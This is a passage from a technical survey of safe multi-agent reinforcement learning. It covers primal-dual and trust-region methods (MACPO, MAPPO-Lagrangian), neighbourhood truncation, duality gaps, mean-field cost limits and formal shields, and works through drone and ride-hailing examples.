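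Primal-dual algorithms solve the problem in the opposite order, with the minimum over $\lambda$ on the outside. They alternate between two steps. With $\lambda$ fixed, they train the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, which any standard algorithm can do. Then they adjust the multiplier with a step size $\beta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - c)\big).$$

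Reversing the order is harmless only if both orders give the same value. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. If at most 1% of swaps may end in a collision, then with the earlier figures (−10 and 5% collisions for crossing, −14 and none for the detour), the best policy crosses in one episode out of five and has a return of −13.2. In the opposite order, the minimum is at $\lambda$ = 80, where crossing and the detour score equally, and the value is again −13.2. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that strong duality holds in general for a single learner, even though the problem is not convex.

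How the multiplier reaches 80 affects safety during training. With $\beta$ = 100, each round of crossing raises $\lambda$ by 4 and each round of detours lowers it by 1. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, the drones cross in about the first 20 rounds and in roughly one round out of five after that. The collision rate averaged over many rounds approaches 1%, but the policy in any single round either never collides or collides five times as often as the limit allows. A neural network changes more gradually than this idealised learner, but according to *TRIDENT* (2026), a paper on safe multi-agent training, multipliers oscillate before policies satisfy the constraints, and policies routinely take unsafe actions in the meantime.

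### How MACPO updates the agents

MACPO, the algorithm by Gu and colleagues, tries to avoid such swings by keeping every update small enough that no limit can break. It relies on the advantage function $A_\pi(s,\mathbf{a})$, the difference between the expected return after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and the expected return if the group simply follows its current policy. For $n$ agents taken in any order, the joint advantage is exactly a sum of individual terms:

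$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A_\pi^{h}\big(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:h-1}, a^h\big).$$

Term $h$ is the gain from agent $h$'s action when the agents before it have picked theirs and the agents after it follow their current policies. Unlike VDN and QMIX, this decomposition needs no assumption about the form of the joint value.

The two drones at the narrow gap show why the order matters. Suppose both are waiting, for a return of 0. If drone 1 goes, the return rises to 1. If drone 2 then goes too, the return drops to −10, a change of −11. The two changes add up to −10, the total change in return. If each drone had instead calculated its gain assuming the other would wait, both would have expected +1 and gone.

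Each round of the algorithm therefore runs in sequence:

1. Compute the advantages for the reward and for every cost under the current joint policy.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Let each agent in turn choose a new policy that maximises its own term, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. The agent may choose only among policies that pass a test on its costs.

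The test comes from a bound on how much a cost can rise when all the agents change their policies from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max |A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $L^i_j$ is the predicted change in cost from agent $i$'s new policy alone, assuming the group keeps visiting the same states. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions over actions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The superscript "max" means it is taken at the state where the old and new policies differ most. The sum is a worst-case allowance for everything the prediction leaves out, including the effects of the other agents' policy changes.

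Each agent deducts from its limit what the agents before it have used. Later agents' changes also affect the costs, so the algorithm caps how far each agent may change its policy. Gu and colleagues prove that the reward then never falls from one round to the next and that every cost stays within its limit. The proof proceeds round by round, so it requires the first joint policy to be within the limits. Their experiments also started from unsafe policies, which the theorem's safety guarantee does not cover.

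The allowance is very small in practice. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, the coefficient is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01² = 39,600. If an agent's expected cost is one unit below its limit and its predicted change is zero, the divergences can total at most 1/39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for each of ten agents. A drone choosing between left and right could then raise its probability of turning left from 50% to about 50.11% in one update. The table extends this to larger groups and gives the minimum number of updates needed to reach 95%, if one unit of slack were available every time.

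| Agents | Divergence allowed to each | Largest shift from 50% | Updates to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 points | about 500 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.036 points | about 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.011 points | about 5,000 |

The divergence grows with the square of a small shift in probability, so a hundred times as many agents means policy updates a tenth as large. Assuming an advantage of at most 1 is also optimistic. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost of an episode can reach 100, and so can the advantage, which would make the coefficient 3.96 million.

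Updating agents in sequence also takes time. If one agent's update takes a tenth of a second, a round takes one second with ten agents and 100 seconds with a thousand.

### What the working version leaves out

Nobody can compute the largest divergence over all states of a big problem, so the version of MACPO that Gu and colleagues ran limits the average divergence over visited states to a fixed $\delta$. Its cost test keeps the predicted change $L^i_j$ but drops the sum over agents. The algorithm then treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, solves this simpler problem, and shortens the resulting step by trial (a line search) until it passes the checks. If no step within the trust region meets the cost limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

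With ten agents and $\delta$ = 0.01, for example, each agent may move about 4,000 times as far, measured in divergence, as the theorem would allow. If all ten move that far, the dropped term is at least 39,600 × 10 × 0.01 = 3,960. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1, so the bound gives no information for steps of this size.

An average over visited states is a particularly weak check on collisions. If the drones come close to one another in only one step out of a thousand, the average divergence can be 0.01 even when the divergence in those steps is 10. A drone that almost certainly braked before the update could then brake with a probability of about 0.005%. The cost estimates might not show the change until the drones had come close again several times. *SafeDiSTL* gives the finite line search as another reason why practical updates lose the guarantee. The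 theorem still explains the algorithm's form, but whether a trained group respects its limits has to be measured.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, from the same paper, gives each agent a multiplier for each of its costs and replaces the divergence limit with clipping, a rule that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. This avoids a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would have 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. Gu and colleagues point out that the five gradient steps they used per round can be too few to enforce the limits early in training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* classifies the method as not guaranteeing hard constraints. Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots in which separate agents control parts of one body, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more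 reward than MACPO.

### Limiting each agent to its neighbourhood

MACPO's advantage functions depend on the full state, which a large group can neither store in a table nor transmit in flight. One remedy is to limit each agent to information from its κ-hop neighbourhood, the agents at most κ links away. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Lagrangian method that does this and also trains without a central computer.

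Their model describes each agent by its occupancy measure $\mu_i(s_i,a_i)$, the expected discounted number of times that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in local state $s_i$. The group maximises the average of $f_i(\mu_i)$, and each agent must keep its own $g_i(\mu_i)$ at or above zero. When $f_i$ and $g_i$ are linear, they give the usual expected reward and expected-cost limit. Nonlinear functions can express other aims, such as visiting many different states or imitating an expert.

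Nonlinear aims have no fixed reward per step, so the algorithm computes a shadow reward, the derivative of $f_i$ or $g_i$ at the current occupancy. For example, a designer who wants a drone to visit a charging station five times might write $f = -(\mu - 5)^2$, where $\mu$ is the number of visits. The shadow reward for a visit is then 4 if the drone currently makes three visits and −4 if it makes seven. Ordinary policy-gradient training can use these values as rewards, as long as the algorithm recalculates them after each change of policy.

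To improve its policy, an agent would in principle need every other agent's action values, since its action now can affect costs anywhere in the network later. Ying and colleagues truncate these values. States and actions outside the κ-hop neighbourhood get fixed, arbitrary values, so that each agent can work with its neighbours' information. This is accurate if distant agents hardly matter, an assumption called correlation decay. To state it, let $M_{ij}$ be the largest change in the probabilities of agent $i$'s next state that results from changing only agent $j$'s current state and action. Summed over all next states, the change lies between 0 and 2. The assumption is that, for some $\omega > 0$ and every agent $i$,

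$$\sum_{j} e^{\omega d(i,j)} M_{ij} \le \chi < \frac{2}{\gamma},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between the two agents. Because the weights grow exponentially with distance, influence has to shrink at least as fast.

The policies also have to depend less and less on distant agents. If a change outside the κ-hop neighbourhood alters an agent's action probabilities by at most $c\phi^\kappa$, with $\phi < 1$, then a κ-hop version of the policy changes each agent's occupancy measure by at most

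$$\frac{n\,c\,\phi^\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error falls exponentially with κ but grows with the number of agents $n$. For an illustration, take $\gamma$ = 0.99, $c$ = 1 and agents on a square grid, each linked to the four next to it. The following neighbourhoods keep the error below 1% of the total occupancy, which is 100:

| Agents | κ if $\phi$ = 0.5 | Agents within κ hops | κ if $\phi$ = 0.1 | Agents within κ hops |
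|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 6 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 1,513 | 8 | 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 34 | 2,381 | 10 | 221 |

When influence fades slowly, a group of 100 agents gains nothing, because each agent needs information from all the others. The benefit appears in very large groups or where influence fades quickly. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and a smaller κ may work well in practice.

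### Where correlation decay fails

The sum in the assumption includes each agent's influence on itself. If a drone's position and action fully determine its next position, $M_{ii}$ is already 2. At $\gamma$ = 0.99 the sum has to stay below about 2.02, which leaves about 0.02 for all the other agents. Drones in open air can satisfy this because they do not affect one another's motion. Where warehouse robots can block one another, a robot in the next cell may determine whether its neighbour moves or stays. $M_{ij}$ is then 2 for that pair, and the condition fails for every $\gamma$ of one half or more. The assumption also gives no savings where all agents depend on one hub, such as a shared lift or a dispatcher, because every agent is then within two hops of every other.

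Collision limits are also hard to express in this model, because an agent's constraint depends only on its own local states and actions, while a collision depends on the positions of two agents. A designer could add the neighbours' positions to each drone's local state, but the neighbours' movements would then change that state directly, and $M_{ij}$ would be large even in open air. The model is better suited to energy limits in wireless networks, one of the applications Ying and colleagues list, than to keeping drones apart.

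Even where the assumption holds, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only to a first-order stationary point. At such a point, no small change of the parameters improves the Lagrangian to first order, but a quite different policy may be much better. Ying and colleagues aim for stationary points because finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. With exact gradients, the error shrinks at a rate of $O(T^{-2/3})$ over $T$ rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many rounds. With sampled data, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples for an error of $\epsilon$, so the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as many samples. Truncation leaves a remaining error of order $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$, where $\phi_0$ is below 1.

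Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply κ-hop truncation to the trust-region approach instead. They truncate the advantage function and let the agents update κ-hop policies in sequence, as in MACPO. They prove that the group can then improve its reward and meet its cost limits. Like MACPO's, this proof relies on bounds on small policy changes. Their practical algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the constrained updates with Lagrange multipliers.

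In tests on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that performance improved considerably once κ reached 3, and came close to or exceeded that of MAPPO-Lagrangian on some tasks. One task uses a four-legged robot whose four agents each control two joints. In any connected network of four agents, three hops are enough to reach every agent, so κ = 3 removes the truncation entirely on that task. The result does not show how well truncation works with hundreds of agents.

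### The duality gap

The zero gap in the drone swap depended on all four drones crossing in the same episode, which the best policy had them do in one episode out of five. A single controller can arrange this with one random draw. Drones with independent policies would each make their own draw, so some would cross while others flew round the edge.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that independence of this kind can create a positive duality gap. Their counterexample has one state and two agents, like two drones that carry a load together and choose corridor A or B at every step. They earn 1 if they choose the same corridor and 0 otherwise. One safety score counts the steps on which both take A, and another counts those on which both take B. With $\gamma$ = 1/2, each score can reach at most 2 and must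 be at least 1/8. This minimum could come from noise rules that forbid sending all traffic through one corridor.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and the second drone choose A. The problem is then

$$\max_{p,q}\; 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

The best independent policies have $p = q = 1/4$ or $p = q = 3/4$ and earn 5/4. At $p = q = 1/4$, the drones choose different corridors with probability 3/8. Reversing the order of the maximum and minimum gives a value of 2, so the duality gap is $2 - 5/4 = 3/4$.

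A primal-dual algorithm performs badly on this example. For any multipliers, the best response is for both drones to always take A or always take B. When they take A, the multiplier for B rises until they switch to B, and then the multiplier for A rises until they switch back. When Chen and colleagues ran the algorithm, it alternated between these two policies, each of which violates one of the limits. More training does not help, and their bound on the violation includes a term, equal to twice the duality gap, that does not shrink with the number of rounds.

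The difficulty comes from the shape of the set of possible occupancy measures. For a single controller, this set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable, and the constrained problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Requiring agents to act independently adds quadratic equations that make the set non-convex, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem. The difficulty arises only when independence is combined with cost limits. Without the limits, a cooperative group always has an optimal deterministic policy, which independent agents can follow without loss.

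The result undermines the common practice of justifying primal-dual methods for groups by carrying over single-agent theory. Chen and colleagues criticise the analysis by Ying and colleagues, among others, because it shows convergence to a stationary point without establishing how good the final policy is or how much it breaks the limits. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts that the gap can be positive and treats it as a basic difficulty of enforcing limits shared by the group. But Chen and colleagues do not show that a gap is common or large, only that some problems have one and that it is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

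### Ways around the gap

The corridor problem has a simple solution outside the class of policies that Chen and colleagues consider. If the drones share a coin toss before each episode and both take A on heads and B on tails, they always agree, earn 2, and average 1 on each safety score. A clock would work as well in this example, since the drones could take A on the first step and B on all later ones. Shared random numbers are easy to arrange, because agents can agree on a list before they take off. However, a requirement on the average can be weak. With the coin toss, each episode uses only one corridor and meets only one of the two safety requirements.

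This may also explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for cooperating agents that each see only part of the state. The proof uses a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies. The two results are compatible if the agents can use a shared signal to randomize over whole joint policies.

Agents can also coordinate through the multipliers. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, from 2026, concerns agents whose motions are separate but who share a limited resource. In its tests, agents that learned independently failed to find policies within the limit, because none could tell how much it should contribute. The method adds the multipliers to each policy's observations, and neighbouring agents exchange multiplier values until they agree. In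 the corridor example, both drones could read a multiplier to decide when to switch, much as they do with the shared coin. The method does not cover robots that block or push one another, because it requires the agents' motions to be separate.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative without multipliers, which checks the safety scores in random order. If it finds one that is too low, all the agents take a step to raise that score. Otherwise they take a step to raise the reward. On the corridor problem, this algorithm converges close to $p = q$ = 1/4 from suitable starting points. It also has an error, which depends on how far the joint advantage differs from the sum of the agents' separate advantages. At the narrow gap with both drones waiting, the joint advantage of going is −10 and the separate ones add up to 2, a difference of 12. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which this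 algorithm never finds a feasible policy, while the primal-dual algorithm finds the best policy in one round.

Another way to avoid the duality gap is to let one agent at a time solve its own constrained problem. With the other agents' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, for which strong duality holds. Alatur and colleagues take this approach for potential games, in which any agent's gain from changing only its own policy equals the change in one shared function. Their algorithm repeatedly makes the single-agent policy change that improves this function most. It provably converges to a Nash policy while keeping exploration safe, though only for problems small enough to write as tables. *Independent Learning In Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) extended the theory to agents that observe only the shared state and their own actions and rewards.

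A Nash policy can be far from the best one. In the corridor problem, if both drones choose at random with $p = q = 1/2$, neither can gain by changing its policy alone. They earn 1 instead of 5/4, and would earn 2 with a shared coin.

Some recent methods change the update itself to address unsafe policies during training. *TRIDENT* replaces the multipliers with a Lyapunov constraint that requires every new policy to bring the group closer to the safe set by a fixed proportion, and it updates the agents one after another. For single agents, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) introduced C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region to contain only policies within the cost limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes C-TRPO as hard to scale because of its computational overhead and its sensitivity to large networks and batches, and offers a simpler approximation. A multi-agent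 version of C-TRPO would still have to account for the sum of all the agents' changes, which makes MACPO's exact steps so small.

### Is a limit on average cost a safety standard?

Li and Azizan (2024) object to this whole line of work in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*. They argue that a limit on discounted cumulative cost does not ensure safety at all times, and that these methods often ignore states in which a violation is already inevitable, as when the two drones can no longer brake. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related point that it is not obvious what a limit on a discounted sum implies for the original safety requirement.

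If every unsafe step costs 1, the earlier inequality between the probability of failure and the expected number of unsafe steps can be adapted to discounting. A violation at or before step $H$ adds at least $\gamma^H$ to the discounted cost, so a policy with expected cost at most $c$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{violation by step } H] \le \frac{c}{\gamma^H}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.001, the probability of a violation in the first 200 steps is at most 0.75%. Over 1,000 steps the bound is above 23, which is useless for a probability. A useful bound therefore requires both a strict limit and a discount factor suited to the length of the task. If each of 100 agents only meets its own limit of 0.001, the bound for the group over 200 steps rises to 75%.

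Limiting expected cost can be reasonable even though it doesn't guarantee safety at all times. Gu and colleagues point out that barrier certificates and shields, the usual ways to get that guarantee, either rely on supervised learning or need specific assumptions about the state space and the system's dynamics. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need no model of the environment, so they can run where none is available. Safety at all times can also be impossible. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, every policy has some chance of a collision, so requiring zero violations would rule out flying. An expected-cost limit still distinguishes better policies from worse ones. And for some quantities, such as energy bills, network traffic or wear on motors, the operator cares about the average.

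This reply is convincing for averages of that kind, but much less so for collisions. Even if the lack of a model makes a stronger guarantee unavailable, the weaker one may still be insufficient. An operator of delivery drones could sensibly use an expected-cost limit for energy and noise, and a separate mechanism that checks every action in flight to enforce the minimum distance between drones.

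## Proofs for populations treated as a distribution

An algorithm that truncates to a κ-hop neighbourhood still needs information about which agents are neighbours. The mean-field approximation ignores identities and replaces the agents with the distribution of their states, meaning the share of the population in each state, so the size of the problem no longer depends on the number of agents. Several proofs show that limits on cost or crowding hold for such populations, but these limits apply to the population as a whole.

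### From agents to shares

The approximation suits the setting described in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control* (2026), a large population of identical agents that influence one another weakly and only through their distribution. If a hundred drones patrol an area with 25 cells, they have 25¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³⁹, joint states. If the drones are interchangeable, a planner needs only the share of drones in each cell, which is a list of 25 numbers whether there are a hundred drones or ten thousand.

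Formally, each agent's reward, cost and next state may depend only on its own state $x$, its own action $u$, and the distributions $\mu$ of all states and $\nu$ of all actions. Every agent follows the same policy $\pi(u \mid x, \mu)$. In an infinite population the agents' random differences cancel out, so the distribution evolves without randomness:

$$\mu_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x,u} P(x' \mid x, u, \mu_t, \nu_t)\; \pi(u \mid x, \mu_t)\; \mu_t(x).$$

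The monograph *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the population as one decision problem whose state is $\mu$, so methods for a single learner apply. This version, for cooperating agents, is called mean-field control. In mean-field games, each agent pursues its own reward instead.

### Why the error shrinks with the square root

Real groups are finite, so their actual shares fluctuate around the predicted ones. Suppose each of $N$ drones is in a certain cell with probability $p$, independently of the others. The number of drones there has variance $Np(1-p)$, and dividing by $N$ gives a share with standard deviation

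$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p$ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the share of drones in the cell is 4.6 percentage points for 100 drones and 0.46 for 10,000. The smaller group typically has about 25 to 35 drones in the cell, and the larger one about 2,950 to 3,050. If the cell may hold at most 35% of the group, a group of 100 exceeds the limit about 12% of the time, and a group of 10,000 practically never does.

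The same reasoning bounds the error for the whole distribution. The expected absolute errors, summed over all $|\mathcal X|$ cells, are at most $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/N}$. For 25 cells, the bound is 0.5 with 100 drones and 0.05 with 10,000, and it grows as the grid gets finer.

This calculation covers only a single time step. Agents react to the distribution, so an error at one step changes what they do at the next. A proof therefore has to show that these errors do not build up too fast.

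### A limit on average cost

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) proved such a result for an expected-cost constraint. The discounted cost, averaged over all $N$ agents, must not exceed a limit. Subtracting the limit from this average puts the constraint in the form "at most zero".

The difficulty is that a policy may meet the limit with infinitely many agents and slightly exceed it with $N$, or the other way round. Let $G_C$ be the largest difference between the two costs under any policy, and $G_R$ the same for the rewards. Mondal and colleagues solve the mean-field problem with the stricter limit $-G_C$. When $N$ agents then use the resulting policy, their cost can be at most $-G_C + G_C = 0$, so they meet the original limit. Compared with the best policy for $N$ agents, they lose at most

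$$2G_R + \frac{4M_R}{|\zeta_0|(1-\gamma)}\,G_C$$

in reward, where $M_R$ is the largest reward per step and $|\zeta_0|$ is a margin by which at least one policy can stay below the limit. Both $G_R$ and $G_C$ are of order $(\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal U|})/\sqrt N$, where $|\mathcal U|$ is the number of actions. A hundred times as many agents therefore reduces the bound tenfold.

The theorem requires rewards, costs, movements and policies to change smoothly with the distribution, and it holds only above some minimum group size. It also requires $\gamma S_P < 1$, where $S_P$ measures how strongly errors in the distribution reinforce themselves. This condition is strict for long tasks because $S_P$ is at least $1 + L_Q$, where $L_Q$ bounds how sharply a policy may react to the distribution. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_Q$ must be below about 0.01, so an agent could change its probability of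 turning left by only about one percentage point even if the entire population moved from one end of the area to the other.

One step in the reward bound relies on a zero duality gap, which a single learner has but independent agents may not, so the step may need further justification. The argument that costs stay within the limit does not use this step.

Mondal and colleagues also give a primal-dual algorithm that needs on the order of $e^{-6}$ samples to reach an error of order $e$. The approximation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of samples needed to match it grows as $N^3$. With a hundred times as many agents, the approximation error is a tenth as large, but reaching that accuracy takes a million times as many samples.

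The algorithm was tested on simulated firms that decide at each step whether to invest in product quality. Each investment costs 1, and the discounted total, averaged across firms, may be at most 5, half of what a firm would spend if it always invested. The gap between the finite group's reward and the mean-field prediction shrank as the number of firms grew, and the average cost stayed below the limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, some firms could still spend more than 5 if others spent less.

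### Learning an unknown model within limits

Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, require the distribution to be acceptable at every step instead of limiting a discounted total. Their algorithm, Safe-M3-UCRL, also has to learn how the agents move. One of their constraints sets a minimum for the entropy,

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\log\mu(x) \ge C,$$

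which is highest when the agents spread out evenly.

After each episode, the algorithm fits a model of the agents' movements and estimates the model's uncertainty. It then searches for the policy with the highest reward under any model consistent with the data. Because the true movements may differ from the chosen model, the algorithm tightens the constraint to $H(\tilde\mu_t) \ge C + L_h d_t$. Here $\tilde\mu_t$ is the predicted distribution, $d_t$ bounds its distance from the true one, and $L_h$ bounds how fast the constraint value can change with that distance. A logarithmic penalty keeps the optimiser inside the permitted set by going to infinity at the set's edge. The margin $L_h d_t$ shrinks as more data reduce the uncertainty.

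The true distribution satisfies the constraint with high probability in every episode, including during training, if the starting distribution is safe, movements and policies are smooth, and the model is calibrated. Calibrated means that the true movements lie within the model's uncertainty bounds. Jusup and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble of neural networks they used isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Gaussian processes, another type of model, are guaranteed to be calibrated under certain conditions, but the ensemble handled large datasets better.

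The main experiment simulates a ride-hailing fleet in Shenzhen, based on five weeks of vehicle trajectories from 2016. The area is a grid of 25 × 25 cells, each about 550 metres wide. The fleet makes twelve moves of 15 minutes each between 19:00 and 22:00. The reward rises as the distribution of vehicles gets closer to that of passenger demand. The entropy of the vehicle distribution must be at least 85% of its maximum, compared with only 67% for demand, so that outlying districts also get vehicles.

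When a single vehicle reported its trips, the learned policy took about 80 simulated days to match one trained with known movements. With ten reporting vehicles, it took about 15 days. The policy satisfied the constraint at every step, while an earlier version of the algorithm without the constraint violated it. The final entropy was 96% of the maximum in the infinite population and 92% when the same policy steered 10,000 individual vehicles.

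The theoretical margin is much more demanding than these results suggest. The paper bounds the distance by

$$d_t = 2\,t\,\beta\,\bar L^{\,t-1}\sigma_{\max},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the model's largest uncertainty, $\beta$ scales it, and $\bar L$ is at least 3 for vehicles that move as far as their action specifies. With the experiment's $\beta$ = 1 and $L_h$ = 0.1, the margin at the twelfth step is at least 425,000 $\sigma_{\max}$. The gap between the required and the maximum entropy is only 0.97. To satisfy the tightened constraint, the model's uncertainty about a vehicle's next position would have to be below about 3 centimetres, in an area nearly 14 kilometres wide.

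An entropy limit also defines coverage loosely. A fleet spread evenly over only 238 of the 625 cells would reach 85% of the maximum entropy. In the test with 10,000 vehicles, the policy sent some of them into water or to places without roads. Jusup and colleagues attribute this partly to the error from treating a finite fleet as a distribution and partly to the constraint, which protects the population but not individual vehicles.

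The later paper *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) applies the constraint only to available vehicles and leaves out 154 cells of river, parkland and similar terrain. It simulates 18,000 vehicles over six hours in 20-minute steps. Training took about 25 minutes on a graphics processor, and the trained policy produced decisions in a fraction of a second. Two linear programs used for comparison took 12 and 19 minutes, which is most of a step. Requiring 50% of the maximum entropy reduced the share of vehicles with passengers by less than 5% in the best case, but stricter requirements reduced it considerably more.

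### Small groups

Safe-M3-UCRL accounts for uncertainty about how agents move, but Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, point out that such methods ignore the random fluctuations of a finite group. This matters because the best policy often puts the average exactly at the limit. If a cell is limited to 30% of the agents and the policy sends 30% there on average, the actual share exceeds the limit about half the time. With more agents, the share exceeds the limit by less, but it does so about as often.

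Fu and Dubey track the variance of each share along with its mean, and keep the mean below the limit $b$ by a margin:

$$b - \text{mean} \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\sigma.$$

Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with that mean and variance, so the share then exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. For independent agents, with $b$ = 35% and $\delta$ = 0.01, the planned average can be about 30% in a group of 10,000 but only about 8% in a group of 100. The 8% figure is low largely because the inequality is conservative, and an exact calculation for 100 independent agents would allow about 25%.

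In one test, agents cross a wall through three openings, and the probability that more than 30% occupy the same opening at once must be at most 40%. Fu and Dubey compared their method with a planner that limits only the average, using 500 simulated runs for each group size:

| Agents | Violations, average only | Violations, with margin | Reward lost to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 12% | 4.4% |
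| 50 | 44% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 47% | 12% | 1.1% |

With ten agents, their method found no policy that met its own conditions, although the policy it returned met the requirements in simulation. In a second test, at most half of a fleet of electric cars could fast-charge at once, and this limit could be violated up to 30% of the time. With 50 to 200 cars, the average-only planner violated the limit about half the time. The new method violated it 6% to 8% of the time, and its reward was 4% to 8% lower.

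The method gives a strict guarantee only if there are proven bounds on the errors in its estimates of the mean and variance. It also assumes that agents do not physically affect one another, and it limits the risk at each step, not over the whole episode.

### Unlike agents and shared disturbances

If a fleet contains several kinds of agents, a planner can track a separate distribution for each kind. With ten kinds of drones in 25 cells, the planner must track 250 shares, and for 10,000 drones in total the earlier error bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.16. If every drone is different, the approximation saves nothing. Mondal and colleagues mention an extension of the unconstrained theory to agents of different kinds, but their constrained theorem covers only identical agents. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods based on a network of neighbours can retain agents' identities,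 so these methods suit mixed groups better.

Disturbances that affect all agents at once do not average out as the group grows. In the example with $p$ = 0.3, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two drones, perhaps from wind, would keep the standard deviation at or above about 4.6 percentage points however large the group, the same as for 100 independent drones. Fu and Dubey leave such common noise to future work.

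### A safe density can contain collisions

Mean-field constraints suit requirements that concern the population as a whole, such as the load on a transformer, the coverage of a city or the average cost. They are less suited to preventing collisions, which depend on the positions of particular agents.

Suppose 10,000 drones are placed independently and uniformly at random over a square kilometre, all at one altitude. This distribution has the highest possible entropy over that area. The probability that a given pair is within 1 metre of each other is about π in a million, and there are almost 50 million pairs, so on average about 157 pairs are too close. A hundred drones at the same density would have only about 1.6 such pairs. The larger group follows its predicted distribution ten times as closely but has a hundred times as many pairs that are too close.

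A finer grid doesn't solve this. If each cell is one square metre, there are a million cells for the 10,000 drones, and the bound $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/N}$ on the summed error is 10. This error can never exceed 2, so the bound is useless. A cost for collisions is also too coarse, because two crashed drones are only 0.02% of the population, and a limit of 0.1% would allow ten drones to crash.

An operator could use a mean-field policy to set how many drones go to each district and a local safety filter to keep every drone away from its neighbours. But the filter would change how the drones move, so the mean-field guarantee would hold only if the model of their movement included the filter's corrections.

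## Shields computed by formal methods

A mean-field policy needs a separate mechanism to keep individual drones apart. A shield, which a program computes before training, could do this by blocking or replacing unsafe actions. The main obstacle is computing time, so most research on shields for groups is about ways to split the computation.

### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) starts from a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule □¬collision means that no collision ever occurs. A program translates the rule into a finite automaton, which reads events one at a time and enters a rejecting state as soon as they break the rule.

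The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists the possible situations and those that each joint action can lead to. The model can omit much of the environment's detail. For two robots in a corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues include only the distance between the robots.

The program then combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each step the environment makes a move $l$, which covers everything outside the agents' control, and the shield answers with a joint action $a$. The shield loses if the automaton ever enters a rejecting state. Let $F$ be the set of game states in which the rule is still intact, and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows $g$. The program solves the game by removing states in repeated passes:

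$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

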